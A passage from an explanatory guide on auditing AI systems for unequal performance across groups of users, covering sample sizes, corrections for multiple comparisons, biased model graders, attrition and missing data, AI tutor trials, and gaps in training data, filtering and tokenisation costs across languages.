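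A language model sorted the users' messages into five types and the chatbots' replies into seven, such as advice, follow-up questions and agreement with a belief. Chu and colleagues then estimated how likely each type of reply was after each type of message, using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from a system's behaviour what it seems to favour. On conversations held back for checking, this method was about as accurate overall as simply counting how often each type of reply followed each type of message, so an auditor with plenty of data could use the counts instead.

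When people described inner distress, GPT-4.1 gave more advice than Character.AI (by 25 percentage points) and Replika (by 30). Replies also differed between users of the same chatbot.

| Chatbot | Users compared | User's message | Difference in replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | High and low psychological risk | Distress about an outside event | 27 points fewer follow-up questions for high-risk users |
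| Replika | High and low psychological risk | Inner distress | 26 points more follow-up questions for high-risk users |
| Replika | Strongly and weakly attached | Distress about an outside event | 28 points more advice for strongly attached users |
| GPT-4.1 | Women and men | A belief | 19 points more agreement with women |

Chu and colleagues treat all four differences as leads to follow up because some of the groups are tiny. For example, only 12 Replika conversations came from weakly attached users. Only five of the 518 comparisons passed the strictest check against chance, and all five compared conversations on different subjects, not different kinds of people. People at high risk may get fewer questions because they write about different things.

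Long conversations can distort the results too. The Replika conversations averaged 564 messages, but half of them had 30 or fewer. If an auditor pools all the messages, a few talkative people will dominate the total, so it is safer to calculate a rate for each person and then average the rates.

The four-week study also found a change that a single test would miss. When people described inner distress, the share of GPT-4.1's replies that asked a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week. The mix of messages stayed much the same, so it doesn't explain the fall. Chu and colleagues see this as a problem because follow-up questions can keep people from dwelling on their distress. But the study didn't measure whether anyone felt better or worse, and some users may have preferred fewer questions.

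### The users who leave

People who get bad service from an AI system tend to stop using it, so later logs contain fewer failures. Suppose 1,000 of the bank's customers share an accent and each make one request a month. The assistant succeeds 90% of the time for half of them and 30% for the other half. After the first month, 400 of the badly served customers go back to phoning the bank.

| | Customers still using the assistant | Requests completed | Success rate in the logs | Completed, as a share of the original 1,000 |
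|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 60% |
| Second month | 600 | 480 | 80% | 48% |

The assistant appears much improved in the logs, but it hasn't got better for anyone and now completes fewer requests for the group as a whole. If this happens more in one accent group than in another, the gap between them may even seem to close.

Successful users can leave as well, which has the opposite effect. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial of an AI maths tutor in remedial classes in Tennessee, which students leave once they catch up. By the last term, 40% of the students in the study had left. Comparing only those who remained would have left out the students who had improved most, so the researchers kept following everyone who had joined. The average effect was almost the same either way, but they could only know this because they had the leavers'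 test scores.

The bank should do the same by listing customers at the start and checking later whether each of them managed to make their payments, by whatever route. The bank can then also include answers that got no reply. Biswas and Lin had to exclude these because they couldn't tell from a log whether the person was satisfied or gave up, but the bank can look up whether the payment went through.

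The list should include people who hardly use the system. LA School Report describes a Stanford study of another AI tutoring programme. Students were supposed to do two 30-minute sessions a week, but they averaged about two minutes a week in one school district and about five in another.

### Who benefits from AI tutors

Researchers can test whether a system leaves people better off by giving it to a randomly chosen half of them and comparing the two groups' results. Google and Fab AI did this in Sierra Leone, and Oreopoulos and Low did it in Tennessee. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a similar trial at a large US university. The effects below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' scores are spread.

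| Trial | Participants | Average effect | Differences between students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes | +0.26 after eight weeks | Stronger pupils gained more |
| Tennessee | Remedial maths students in 18 schools | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | None detected by earlier score |
| US university | 2,379 students and 30 instructors | −0.37 in final grades | First-generation students, whose parents didn't go to college, lost more |

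In Sierra Leone, the researchers randomly chose about half the classes to use Gemini in half of their maths lessons. Pupils worked in pairs on tasks their teacher had prepared. A gain of 0.26 would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49. The estimated gain rose by 0.195 for every standard deviation by which a pupil's earlier maths score was higher:

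gain = 0.250 + 0.195 × earlier score

A pupil who started one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, and one who started the same distance below gained about 0.06. The formula predicts no gain for a pupil who started about 1.3 standard deviations below the average, but a straight line fitted to all the pupils is unreliable for the few at the bottom. Google and Fab AI acknowledge that new classroom technology often widens gaps, and they suspect that motivation, digital skills and reading hold weaker pupils back. Their results don't support the reading explanation, because pupils' reading scores at the start made no detectable difference to how much they gained.

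The Tennessee trial compared grades within the same school. Some grades practised on the Khan Academy website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, while the others had their usual remedial lessons, often with other software. The trial found no difference in gains by earlier score, but this is weak evidence that the tutor helps everyone equally, because the trial could only rule out large differences and included no strong students. The students also used the tutor very little. In the second year, the typical student sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. The gains were about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without AI, so they probably came from the practice.

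*What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, by Khan Academy's founder, emphasises a larger gain of 0.14, the estimated effect of taking part for a full year. Oreopoulos and Low calculated it by dividing the second-year effect on all students assigned to the programme, 0.084, by the share who were still in remedial classes, about 0.6. This assumes that students got no further benefit once they left. The figure is useful for a student who will stay all year, but a school deciding whether to buy the software should expect something closer to 0.08, because some of its students will leave too.

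At the US university, the drop of 0.37 comes from comparing sections of the same course with and without access to the tutor. Across all courses, the drop was 0.29, with weaker statistical support. Students with access also became much less active on the course website, by 0.90 standard deviations, so the tutor may have replaced some of the work that would have taught them more.

Other trials found benefits for university students. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32, measured mostly by supervised paper exams. Instructors in that trial designed the AI tools for their own classes, and teachers also planned the lessons in Sierra Leone. The way a course uses the tutor may therefore matter as much as the tutor itself, but the trials differ in too many other ways to be sure.

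Strong students don't always gain most. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* describes a trial in which students studied economics for 25 minutes, some with an AI tutor. Access to the tutor raised test scores by 0.23 on average, and the gains were concentrated among students who knew less beforehand but were better at managing their own study. Results can also depend on skill when people use AI at work. Oreopoulos and Low cite a 2025 trial, led by a different Wang, in which human tutors received live suggestions from a language model. The tutors' students mastered more topics, and the least experienced tutors improved most. An inexperienced tutor can pass on a good suggestion straight away, but a struggling pupil still has to understand it.

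### How equal answers can widen a gap

An assistant can give everyone equally good answers and still help some people more than others. Suppose 60% of the bank's confident customers and 40% of its less confident ones can dispute a card charge without help. The bank adds an assistant that explains the process correctly 95% of the time for both groups. Among customers who would otherwise have failed, 80% of the confident ones can follow a correct explanation, compared with 30% of the others. If a wrong explanation doesn't stop anyone who would have managed alone, then

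success with the assistant = success without it + (1 − success without it) × 0.95 × share who can follow the explanation

| Customers | Without the assistant | With the assistant | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 60% | 90.4% | 30.4 points |
| Less confident | 40% | 57.1% | 17.1 points |
| Gap | 20 points | 33.3 points | |

A matched-request test would not detect this problem. Removing the assistant would narrow the gap only by making things worse for the customers it helps, so the bank should keep it and find out why less confident customers can't use the explanation.

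Something similar may have happened in Sierra Leone, but the trial can't show whether it did. Gemini may have given all the pupils equally good explanations, which stronger pupils used better, or it may have given weaker pupils worse ones. If the explanations were worse, the developer has to improve the model. If they were equally good, pupils may need more help from a teacher, just as the bank's customers may need a button that files the dispute for them. Google and Fab AI plan to link what the tutor does to individual results in future trials, which would help distinguish these two possibilities.

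Making help easier to reach may not increase its use. In January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically beside each exercise instead of only after a click. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it. The bank should therefore try its new button on a random half of its customers and count completed disputes in each group, including those from customers who never press the button.

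## Deciding whether a measured gap is real and what it means

Suppose the bank's assistant completes 80% of requests from one group of customers and 75% from another. The difference could come from chance, from the way the auditor scored the answers, or from the groups asking for different things.

### How many people a test needs

By convention, a test should report a gap at most 5% of the time when there is none, and should find a real gap of the chosen size at least 80% of the time. The second figure is called the test's power. To meet both conditions, each group needs about

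n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

people, where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. For 80% and 75%, that is about 1,090 people per group. If the group makes up 2% of customers and the bank tests customers at random, it has to test some 54,500 to find that many.

| Success rates | People per group | Random customers tested, if the group is 2% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | 80 | 4,000 |
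| 80% and 70% | 290 | 14,500 |
| 80% and 75% | 1,090 | 54,500 |
| 80% and 78% | 6,500 | 325,000 |

The last column slightly overstates how many customers need to be tested. A random sample includes so many customers outside the group for comparison that about 600 group members would be enough to detect the 5-point gap, which means testing 30,000 customers. Testing the same people again doesn't replace testing more people, because an assistant that mishears someone once will probably mishear them again.

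Recruiting directly from the small group takes far fewer people, 2,180 in all. But the unweighted average of that sample would be 77.5%, while the true average over all customers is 79.9%, so the auditor has to weight each group by its share of all customers. Members who are easy to recruit may also differ from the rest of the group.

Few audits have groups this large. *KAISEN* (2026) audits models that predict patients' medical risks. Its median subgroup had 308 patients, and its smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30. With 308 people per group, the bank could reliably detect a gap of 10 points but not one of 5.

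A system can pass an audit for a small group only because the test was too weak to detect a gap. In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), a content filter wrongly flagged 4 of 46 harmless items in English and 2 of 12 harmless items for which software couldn't identify the language. The paper concludes that this 8-point gap "does not count as real" because it isn't statistically significant. But the test had only about an 11% chance of detecting a gap of that size, and the counts are compatible with anything from a 37-point gap in the same direction to a 9-point gap in the opposite direction. It would be better to call the result unresolved, as *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends. In that paper's simulations, a real 15-point gap was statistically significant in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members and about 95% when it had 120.

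### Comparing many groups

If 20 groups all get equally good service and the auditor tests each one at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With five outcomes per group, there are 100 tests and about five false alarms on average.

The distance between the best and worst groups is even more misleading. With 100 customers in each of 20 groups and a true success rate of 80% everywhere, the best and worst will differ by about 15 points on average. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) found that common summaries of the gaps between groups are too high for this reason, especially when some groups are small. A simple correction is to subtract the noise:

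real spread² ≈ observed spread² − noise²

Here the spread is the standard deviation of the groups' success rates. If each group has 100 customers and a success rate of about 80%, chance alone produces a spread of about √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. An observed spread of 5 points therefore suggests a real spread of about √(5² − 4²), or 3 points.

There are also corrections for the individual tests. Each test produces a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the groups didn't really differ. Suppose five of the 20 groups have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.03, and the others are above 0.05. Without a correction, the auditor would report five gaps.

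The Holm correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first failure. It keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, and here it confirms one gap. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction compares the k-th smallest p-value with k × 0.05/20 and accepts everything up to the last one that passes. It confirms four gaps, but it only limits false alarms to at most 5% of the reported gaps on average. Uppadhyay and colleagues used it to compare five tiers of languages, from those with little digital text to those with the most, and all ten pairs of tiers still differed.

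Corrections for multiple comparisons make real gaps easier to miss. Testing at 0.05/20 instead of 0.05 raises the number of people needed per group from 1,090 to about 2,080, which most affects groups that are already too small. The bank could name two or three main comparisons in advance and apply Holm only to those. It could screen the other groups with Benjamini–Hochberg, then use new data to confirm any gaps it finds.

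### Combined traits

Older customers whose first language is Bengali may have problems that neither older customers nor Bengali speakers have in general. But if 10% of customers are over 65 and 2% speak Bengali, a random sample of 5,000 will contain only about ten people in both groups.

Some groups are so small that only an extreme result can count as evidence. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates this limit for different group sizes. For example, if the assistant fails 20% of customers overall, three or more failures in a group of five would happen by chance about 6% of the time. A 60% failure rate in that group would therefore not be statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold.

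Auditors often leave such groups out or merge them into "other". *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) instead fits one model to all the groups together, which statisticians call borrowing strength. The model predicts a group's result from its traits, then adjusts the prediction towards what actually happened. In its simplest form,

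estimate = w × group's own result + (1 − w) × prediction

w = real variation² / (real variation² + noise²)

Suppose 10 of 20 older Bengali speakers (50%) succeed, while their age and language predict 70%. If groups typically differ from their predictions by 5 points, and the noise for 20 people is about 10 points, then w, the weight on the group's own result, is 5²/(5² + 10²), or 0.2. The estimate is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 70%, or 66%. The paper reports reliable estimates even for groups with fewer than 25 observations.

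If older Bengali speakers really do succeed only half the time, the estimate hides most of the problem. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) raises this objection for school tests, where uniform borrowing can bias results for the marginalised students who differ most from everyone else. Its method estimates from the data how much to borrow. Refusing to borrow at all can leave small groups without a published result. The US national school assessment, for example, publishes no average for a group with fewer than 62 students.

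The bank could also use other companies' test results. *SureMap* (2024) combines the results of several clients who each test the same model on their own data, so banks that bought the same speech recogniser could improve each other's estimates. Some groups will still be too small, as in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023), where the estimates for American Indian and Alaska Native patients remained too uncertain to use. The auditor should print the raw counts next to any estimate that uses data from elsewhere, so that readers can see how much of it comes from the group itself.

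### Graders that make different mistakes for different groups

A larger sample doesn't help if the scoring is wrong. Suppose the assistant answers 80% of requests correctly for each of two groups, but a model grader is more likely to reject a good answer when the customer writes in dialect. The group that uses dialect more will then appear to get worse answers, however many requests are tested.

| | Really correct | Good answers passed | Bad answers passed | Measured success |
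|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 80% | 95% | 10% | 78% |
| Dialect | 80% | 85% | 10% | 70% |

The grader has created an 8-point gap. Testing a million customers would only make the auditor more confident in it.

There is good evidence that graders treat styles of writing differently. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that informal language drew the heaviest penalties in mathematics, programming and essays, even when graders were told to ignore style. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. After software rewrote the conversations in African American Language, the models picked the better answer about 4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was significant for 12 of the 17 models after a Holm correction.

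All 17 models also scored the rewritten answers lower than the originals. Mire and colleagues had a second set of texts, mostly tweets, which people had written in African American Language and others had translated into mainstream English. On this set, however, 11 of the 17 models gave the African American Language originals a higher average score. Rewritten text tended to score lower in both sets, so part of the penalty may be due to awkward rewriting rather than dialect.

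The direction of a gap can also change with the task. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave ten reward models the same correct answers to problems worded in each dialect. On average, the models scored the answers slightly higher when algorithm problems were in Standard American English and when logic and planning problems were in African American English.

A grader can hide a gap between languages if it scores some languages more generously than others. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) had eight graders score professionally translated versions of the same answers in 23 languages. Hindi and Hebrew got some of the highest scores, while English, French and Italian got some of the lowest, with differences of 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale. If a chatbot wrote slightly worse answers in Hindi than in English, such a grader might score them the same.

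The usual check on a grader would not detect this, because it tests only whether the grader can pick the better of two answers in the same language. Graders in the study did so over 90% of the time. Yet when every language had the same pass mark, the share of answers that passed differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. An auditor who compares languages by absolute scores needs to check those scores directly.

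### Checking a grader against people from the group

The auditor should draw a random sample of answers from each group, including some that the grader rejected, and have at least two people from that group judge each one without seeing the grader's verdict. This shows how often the grader passes good answers (s) and bad ones (f). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to use these rates to correct the result:

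corrected success = (measured success − f) / (s − f)

For the dialect group this gives (0.70 − 0.10) / (0.85 − 0.10), or 80%, which is right. The auditor has to use separate rates for each group. Using the average s of 90% for both would give corrected results of 85% and 75%, and the false gap would grow from 8 points to 10.

Another method is to take the grader's average over all the answers and add the average of the human score minus the grader score in the sample. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 human labels for this, which is far too low for finding small gaps. If people and the grader disagree on 9% of answers, a correction based on 15 labels is uncertain by about 15 points either way. With 400 labels, the uncertainty falls to about 3 points, but the 400 human labels alone would give about 4, so the grader saves less work than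 one might hope.

Raters from outside the group can share the grader's bias. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026), native Japanese speakers marked down learners' writing, most severely on fluency, and so did the models. The three graders that Burkert and colleagues used agreed with each other more often than the linguists did, scoring translations within one point of each other 92% of the time compared with 79%, but they could all be making the same mistake.

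Comparing graders with human judgments matters most for low-resource languages. For Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia, *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) found a moderate correlation between graders and native speakers on grammar (0.46) but no significant correlation on whether the text was proper Bashkir (0.16). On the second measure, the graders preferred the small, old GPT-2 to a modern Russian model, while the native speakers preferred the modern one. A review, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), lists several published graders that nobody had compared with human judgments.

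Even after a careful check, mistakes in the human labels can distort the result. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that these mistakes carry over into the estimates of s and f. Every customer also belongs to several groups, so a correction for dialect can leave errors that vary with age. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) adjusts a grader's confidence for many overlapping groups at once, but the auditor has to know which groups to include.

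### Why equal performance can be the wrong target

Suppose the bank also uses a model to predict whether customers will repay a loan. In group A, half the customers have a 90% chance of repaying and half have a 10% chance, and the bank's records show which is which. In group B, the chances are 60% and 40%. The best possible predictions are right 90% of the time for A and 60% for B. Unless it finds better information about B, the bank can equalise these figures only by making worse predictions about A.

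Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that when groups differ in their circumstances, even an ideal predictor generally performs better for some groups than for others. An ideal predictor gives the exact probability of an outcome based on the available information, so larger or more representative data would not remove the gap.

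A more sensible requirement is that a score should mean the same thing for everyone. Of the customers the model gives a 60% chance of repaying, 60% should repay, whichever group they belong to. But a useless model can also pass this test. In the example, half of each group repays, so a model that gave every customer a 50% chance would pass without distinguishing those who will repay from those who won't.

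The argument also assumes that the available information is fixed. If records predict repayment badly for group B, the bank could look for better ones, such as rent payments. The argument also does little to justify a speech recogniser's errors. If people who share a speaker's accent understand the recording easily, it contains enough information, and the recogniser is at fault.

To interpret a gap, the auditor has to make assumptions about why the groups differ. Pfohl and colleagues draw these as causal graphs, diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. The table shows four simple cases for a model that isn't told each person's group.

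| How the groups differ | Example | What accounts for unequal performance |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | One group earns less, but people with equal incomes repay equally often | The information the model uses |
| Outcomes in the same circumstances | Incomes are similar, but one group has debts missing from the records | Neither the information nor the outcome alone |
| How common the outcome is | Fraud is more common in one group but looks the same | The outcome |
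| What the outcome looks like | Fraud is equally common but leaves different traces | Neither the information nor the outcome alone |

The auditor can test such an explanation with a weighted estimate. This means reweighting the results for all customers until their mix of, say, incomes matches the group's, and then calculating

remaining gap = group's result − reweighted result for everyone

If nothing remains of the gap, the difference in incomes can account for it. This is a kind of conditional independence test, which checks whether group membership still predicts performance once income is known. Pfohl and colleagues tried it on Californian census data. Differences in the recorded information accounted for much of the gap between racial and ethnic groups in predicting who earned over $50,000, but generally not in predicting who had public health insurance.

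### Whether to hold difficulty constant

The same calculation works for the bank's assistant, with the difficulty of the request in place of income.

| First language | Simple requests completed | Hard requests completed | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 855 of 900 (95%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 91.5% |
| Bengali | 380 of 400 (95%) | 360 of 600 (60%) | 74.0% |

The overall gap is 17.5 points. If English speakers had made hard requests as often as Bengali speakers, their success rate would have been 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 60% = 74%, and there would have been no gap.

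Whether the auditor should make that adjustment depends on why Bengali speakers make more hard requests. They may do simple things in the bank's app and call only about disputes. In that case the assistant treats both groups alike, and the bank can help Bengali speakers most by getting better at disputes for everyone. But the assistant may mishear Bengali names and send payments to the wrong people, which turns simple requests into disputes. Adjusting for difficulty would then hide the assistant's fault, because the fault caused the difficulty.

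Training can cause the same confusion. Disputes may be hard for the assistant only because the developer trained it on very few of them. Pfohl and colleagues warn that a weighted estimate can't distinguish a gap that even the best model would have from one caused by a poorly fitted model. Uppadhyay and colleagues explained gaps between languages using features that account for 92% of the variation on reasoning tests. Adjusting for those features would remove most of the gap, but one of them is a shortage of text, which doesn't justify the bad service it causes.

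*Understanding Subgroup Performance Differences of Fair Predictors Using Causal Models*, an earlier version of the causal study, stresses that choosing what to hold constant requires knowledge of the subject. At the bank, experienced staff could rate the difficulty of each request without seeing how the assistant handled it. The report should give the failure rates both with and without adjustment for difficulty, because 26% of Bengali speakers' requests still fail, whatever the reason.

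Holding a variable constant can also reveal a gap. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, had a model grade 12,100 essays from the TOEFL English exam that human examiners had already placed in a low, medium or high band. The model chose the same band as the examiners at similar rates for every first language, from 75.6% to 79.8%. Comparing essays within the same band, however, revealed a clear gap between first languages.

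| Writer's first language | All essays | Medium band | High band |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 76.5% | 63.6% | 85.6% |
| Japanese | 79.1% | 91.9% | 51.6% |

The model tended to give German speakers higher scores than Japanese speakers in the same band. It therefore placed many medium essays by German speakers too high and many high essays by Japanese speakers too low, and these errors nearly cancelled out in the totals. A Japanese speaker who wrote an excellent essay had almost an even chance of getting too low a band. Gayed points out that this doesn't prove bias, because the bands are broad and the German speakers' essays within each one may really have been better. Checking that would require the examiners' exact scores, which the public data don't include.

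### When the data leave people out

No adjustment is safe if people's chance of being missing from the data depends on both their group and their result. Suppose the assistant succeeds for 80% of customers in each of two groups, and the bank measures this with a survey. In group A, 20% of customers reply whether or not the assistant succeeded for them. In group B, 20% reply if it succeeded, but only 10% reply if it failed.

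| | Successes among replies | Failures among replies | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, 1,000 customers | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| Group B, 1,000 customers | 160 | 20 | 89% |

The survey shows group B getting better service. If B's true success rate were 67%, the survey would show 80% for both groups, and the auditor would report no gap.

Pfohl and colleagues work out when missing data damage predictions in this way. If a person's chance of being included in the data depends only on their group, or only on information the model already uses, an ideal predictor built from the data still works for everyone. If inclusion depends only on the outcome, the scores can be wrong for everyone, but a given score still means the same thing in each group. If inclusion depends on the outcome and the group together, the scores can be wrong by different amounts for different groups, and this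 can't be detected from the collected data alone.

The bank could correct its survey by counting each reply from a customer in group B whom the system failed ten times and every other reply five times, which brings both groups back to 80%. But it can learn the response rates behind these weights only from outside the survey, for example by checking payment records for a random sample of customers who never replied.

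## Checking who is represented in training text and human ratings

If a gap remains after the auditor has checked for chance, biased scoring and missing people, the auditor can look for its cause in the developer's training data. A group can be missing from the text a language model learned from, or from the human ratings of its answers. Because the bank didn't build its model, the auditor will often have to rely on open datasets that resemble the developer's.

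### Counting what the text contains

The auditor starts with a random sample of documents and uses software to identify the language of each. Speakers of each language should check some of the results, because one label can cover very different writing. *Beyond Bilingual* (Bush, Minnaar and colleagues, 2026) describes a Creole that is called Papiamentu and spelled by sound on Curaçao, but called Papiamento and spelled by word origin on Aruba. Language-identification resources give both the same code, so a count by code wouldn't show if one spelling was nearly absent.

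Many open datasets come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) grouped 101 languages by how much text they have there. Seven had more than 100 billion tokens each, while 36 had at most 10 million, which in English would be about a hundred novels. Finished training mixtures can also be very uneven. Only 8% of the tokens Meta used for Llama 3 were not English, according to *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025).

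Counting the places text comes from is harder, because a page in Spanish may come from Madrid or Lima. Some web addresses end in a country code, but a ".com" page could come from anywhere. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) instead searched the text for nationalities and people's names, then looked up where those people were born. This measures which places the text is about, but a foreign journalist may have written it.

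Even a careful count of dialect text can be far too high. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier to look for African American English in 12 open collections. In FineWeb-Edu, a collection restricted to educational text, the share was only 0.0009%. Three native speakers then read some of the documents the classifier had picked out of C4, a widely used collection. They found recognisable features of the dialect in 45% of the documents the classifier was least sure about, but in only 23% of those it was most sure about. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

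The native speakers thought that 51% of the texts with dialect features probably didn't come from a native speaker. Most of these looked machine-made, and some were companies' social media posts imitating the dialect. An auditor should therefore report both the share of documents that the software identifies as a dialect and the share of those that native speakers accept as real.

### What the filters removed

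Developers throw away most of the web text they collect. According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), the filters used to build RefinedWeb, a well-known dataset, keep 13% of the collected text. To check whether a filter treats groups differently, the auditor runs it on text from each group and compares the share it removes from each.

C4 allows this comparison because it exists in two versions, with and without a blocklist that removes any page containing a listed word. The blocklist cut the whole collection by 8%, from 395 million documents to 365 million, but it cut the documents classified as African American English by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604. Some of that loss was intended, since the native speakers judged that the blocklist had removed many offensive or stereotyped texts. The blocklist also changed the grammar of the texts that remained. Sentences that omit "is" or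 "are", such as "He running", were the most common feature before filtering and much rarer afterwards.

Newer filters score each document with a model instead of checking it against a list of words. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than mainstream English. Most of them were less likely to remove transcripts of ordinary conversation than tweets or song lyrics. But few such transcripts are online, so even with a better filter, the developer would have to seek out everyday speech.

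Filters can also remove what other people write about a group. Stranisci and colleagues ran four filters on English sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, a list of sexual vocabulary flagged 77% of those that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. These rates don't measure how often the list would remove an ordinary mention of a transgender person. A list of slurs flagged transgender mentions slightly less often. In a smaller sample, two linguistics students would have kept 88.5% of the content the filters flagged, but the researchers had chosen that sample to include many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

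Strict filtering can remove some groups' text, and the evidence that it makes a better model is mixed. In *HPLT 3.0* (2025), Spanish models trained on low-rated text were clearly worse, but training on only the top-rated text didn't clearly beat using everything. The researchers suspect that the top-rated text was too uniform.

### What tokenisation costs

Before a model reads any text, a tokeniser splits it into tokens. In the most common method, the developer starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair until the vocabulary is full. Frequent English words become single tokens, while words in rare languages stay in fragments. The fragmentation is worse for scripts such as Khmer, in which one character takes up three bytes.

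To measure the result, the auditor takes professional translations of the same text and calculates

premium = tokens in the translation / tokens in the English original

Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, did this for 124 translations of a set of news articles. The table shows four languages.

| Language | OpenAI (GPT-5 family) | Google (Gemma 3) | Alibaba (Qwen3) | Mistral (Tekken) |
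|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.36 | 1.41 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Wolof | 1.62 | 1.64 | 1.79 | 1.73 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 1.34 | 4.56 | 1.84 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 2.43 | 6.27 | 14.32 |

The premium depends on the tokeniser as well as the script. Hindi needs fewer tokens than French with Google's tokeniser and nearly three times as many with Alibaba's. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found a similar contrast for Bengali, with a premium of 1.56 for GPT-4o and about 4.5 for two open-weight models. Someone who runs an open-weight model to avoid paying a provider may therefore get a slower system that fits less text in its context window.

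With a premium of 3.24, processing a letter in Khmer costs 3.24 times as much as processing the same letter in English. A model with room for 128,000 tokens can hold only as much Khmer text as would take 39,500 tokens in English. Replies also take longer, because the model writes one token at a time. Long conversations widen the cost difference if the software sends the whole history again at each turn. Google charges twice as much per token for Gemini 3.1 Pro prompts above 200,000 tokens. In Serval's simulation, a French conversation passed 200,000 tokens at turn 29 and an English one at turn 41. Between those turns, each French turn cost 2.8 times as much as the English one.

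Premiums don't show which provider is cheapest. Claude's tokeniser has a lower French premium than Llama 3's (1.45 against 1.58), but it splits all text more finely. It turned the English articles into 84,000 tokens, while the others produced 52,000 to 54,000. The bank should compare what each provider would charge for the same letter.

Some published premiums need adjusting because they compare tokens per word. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports tokens-per-word premiums with a median of 1.88 for African languages on GPT-5's tokeniser, and 7.4 for Amharic. Suppose a sentence takes 20 words and 25 tokens in English, and 10 long words and 30 tokens in Zulu. The premium per word is 3 / 1.25, or 2.4, but the Zulu sentence uses only 1.2 times as many tokens. The paper also reports characters per token and bytes per token, partly because word counts are unreliable for languages like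 Zulu.

Fragmented text may also make answers worse, though this is less certain. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared ten models on five subjects, and in all 50 comparisons accuracy was lower in languages that needed more tokens per word. But those languages also have less training text, which could explain the pattern.

### When the developer discloses little

Chen and Jumelet couldn't get the training data for any of the six model families they studied, so they used the amount of text in Common Crawl as a stand-in. This is reasonable for ranking languages, but it can't establish what a particular model was trained on, because the developer may have bought, translated or discarded a great deal of text.

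An outsider can still examine a closed tokeniser. Anthropic offers a free service that counts the tokens in a message, including a few that it adds itself. To find out how many it adds, Serval sent the same text once and then twice in one message:

added tokens = 2 × count for one copy − count for two copies

The answer was 7, and subtracting it from each count gave the French premium for Claude. A high premium suggests that the developer built the tokeniser with little text in that language. A low premium is much weaker evidence of how much text the developer used. Serval trained tokenisers on mixtures of French and English, and raising the French share from zero to 25% cut the premium from about 1.82 to 1.17. Raising it further saved few French tokens. The developer may also have trained the model on a different mixture of languages from the one used for the tokeniser.

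Open-weight models allow a more direct test because some developers release both the finished model and a version from before the later training. Chen and Jumelet gave both versions pairs of sentences that differed in one word form, such as "Many details remain" and "Many details remains", and checked which sentence each version assigned a higher probability. Guessing would get 50% right. The table shows averages across the largest model in each family, and the last column gives the accuracy lost as a share of the accuracy above 50%.

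| Text in Common Crawl | Before later training | After later training | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion tokens | 97.9% | 94.5% | 7% |
| 1 to 100 billion | 93.9% | 89.9% | 9% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 83.2% | 79.0% | 13% |
| 10 million or less | 65.3% | 62.5% | 18% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows was already more than 30 points before the later training, which didn't widen it. But the models had learned little grammar in the rarest languages, and during that training they lost a larger share of it than in other languages. Part of the loss may come from the test, since the finished models saw the sentences inside a chat format and the earlier versions didn't. The loss also varied greatly between model families, so a bank should run the test on the model it plans to use.

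### Whether more text closes the gap

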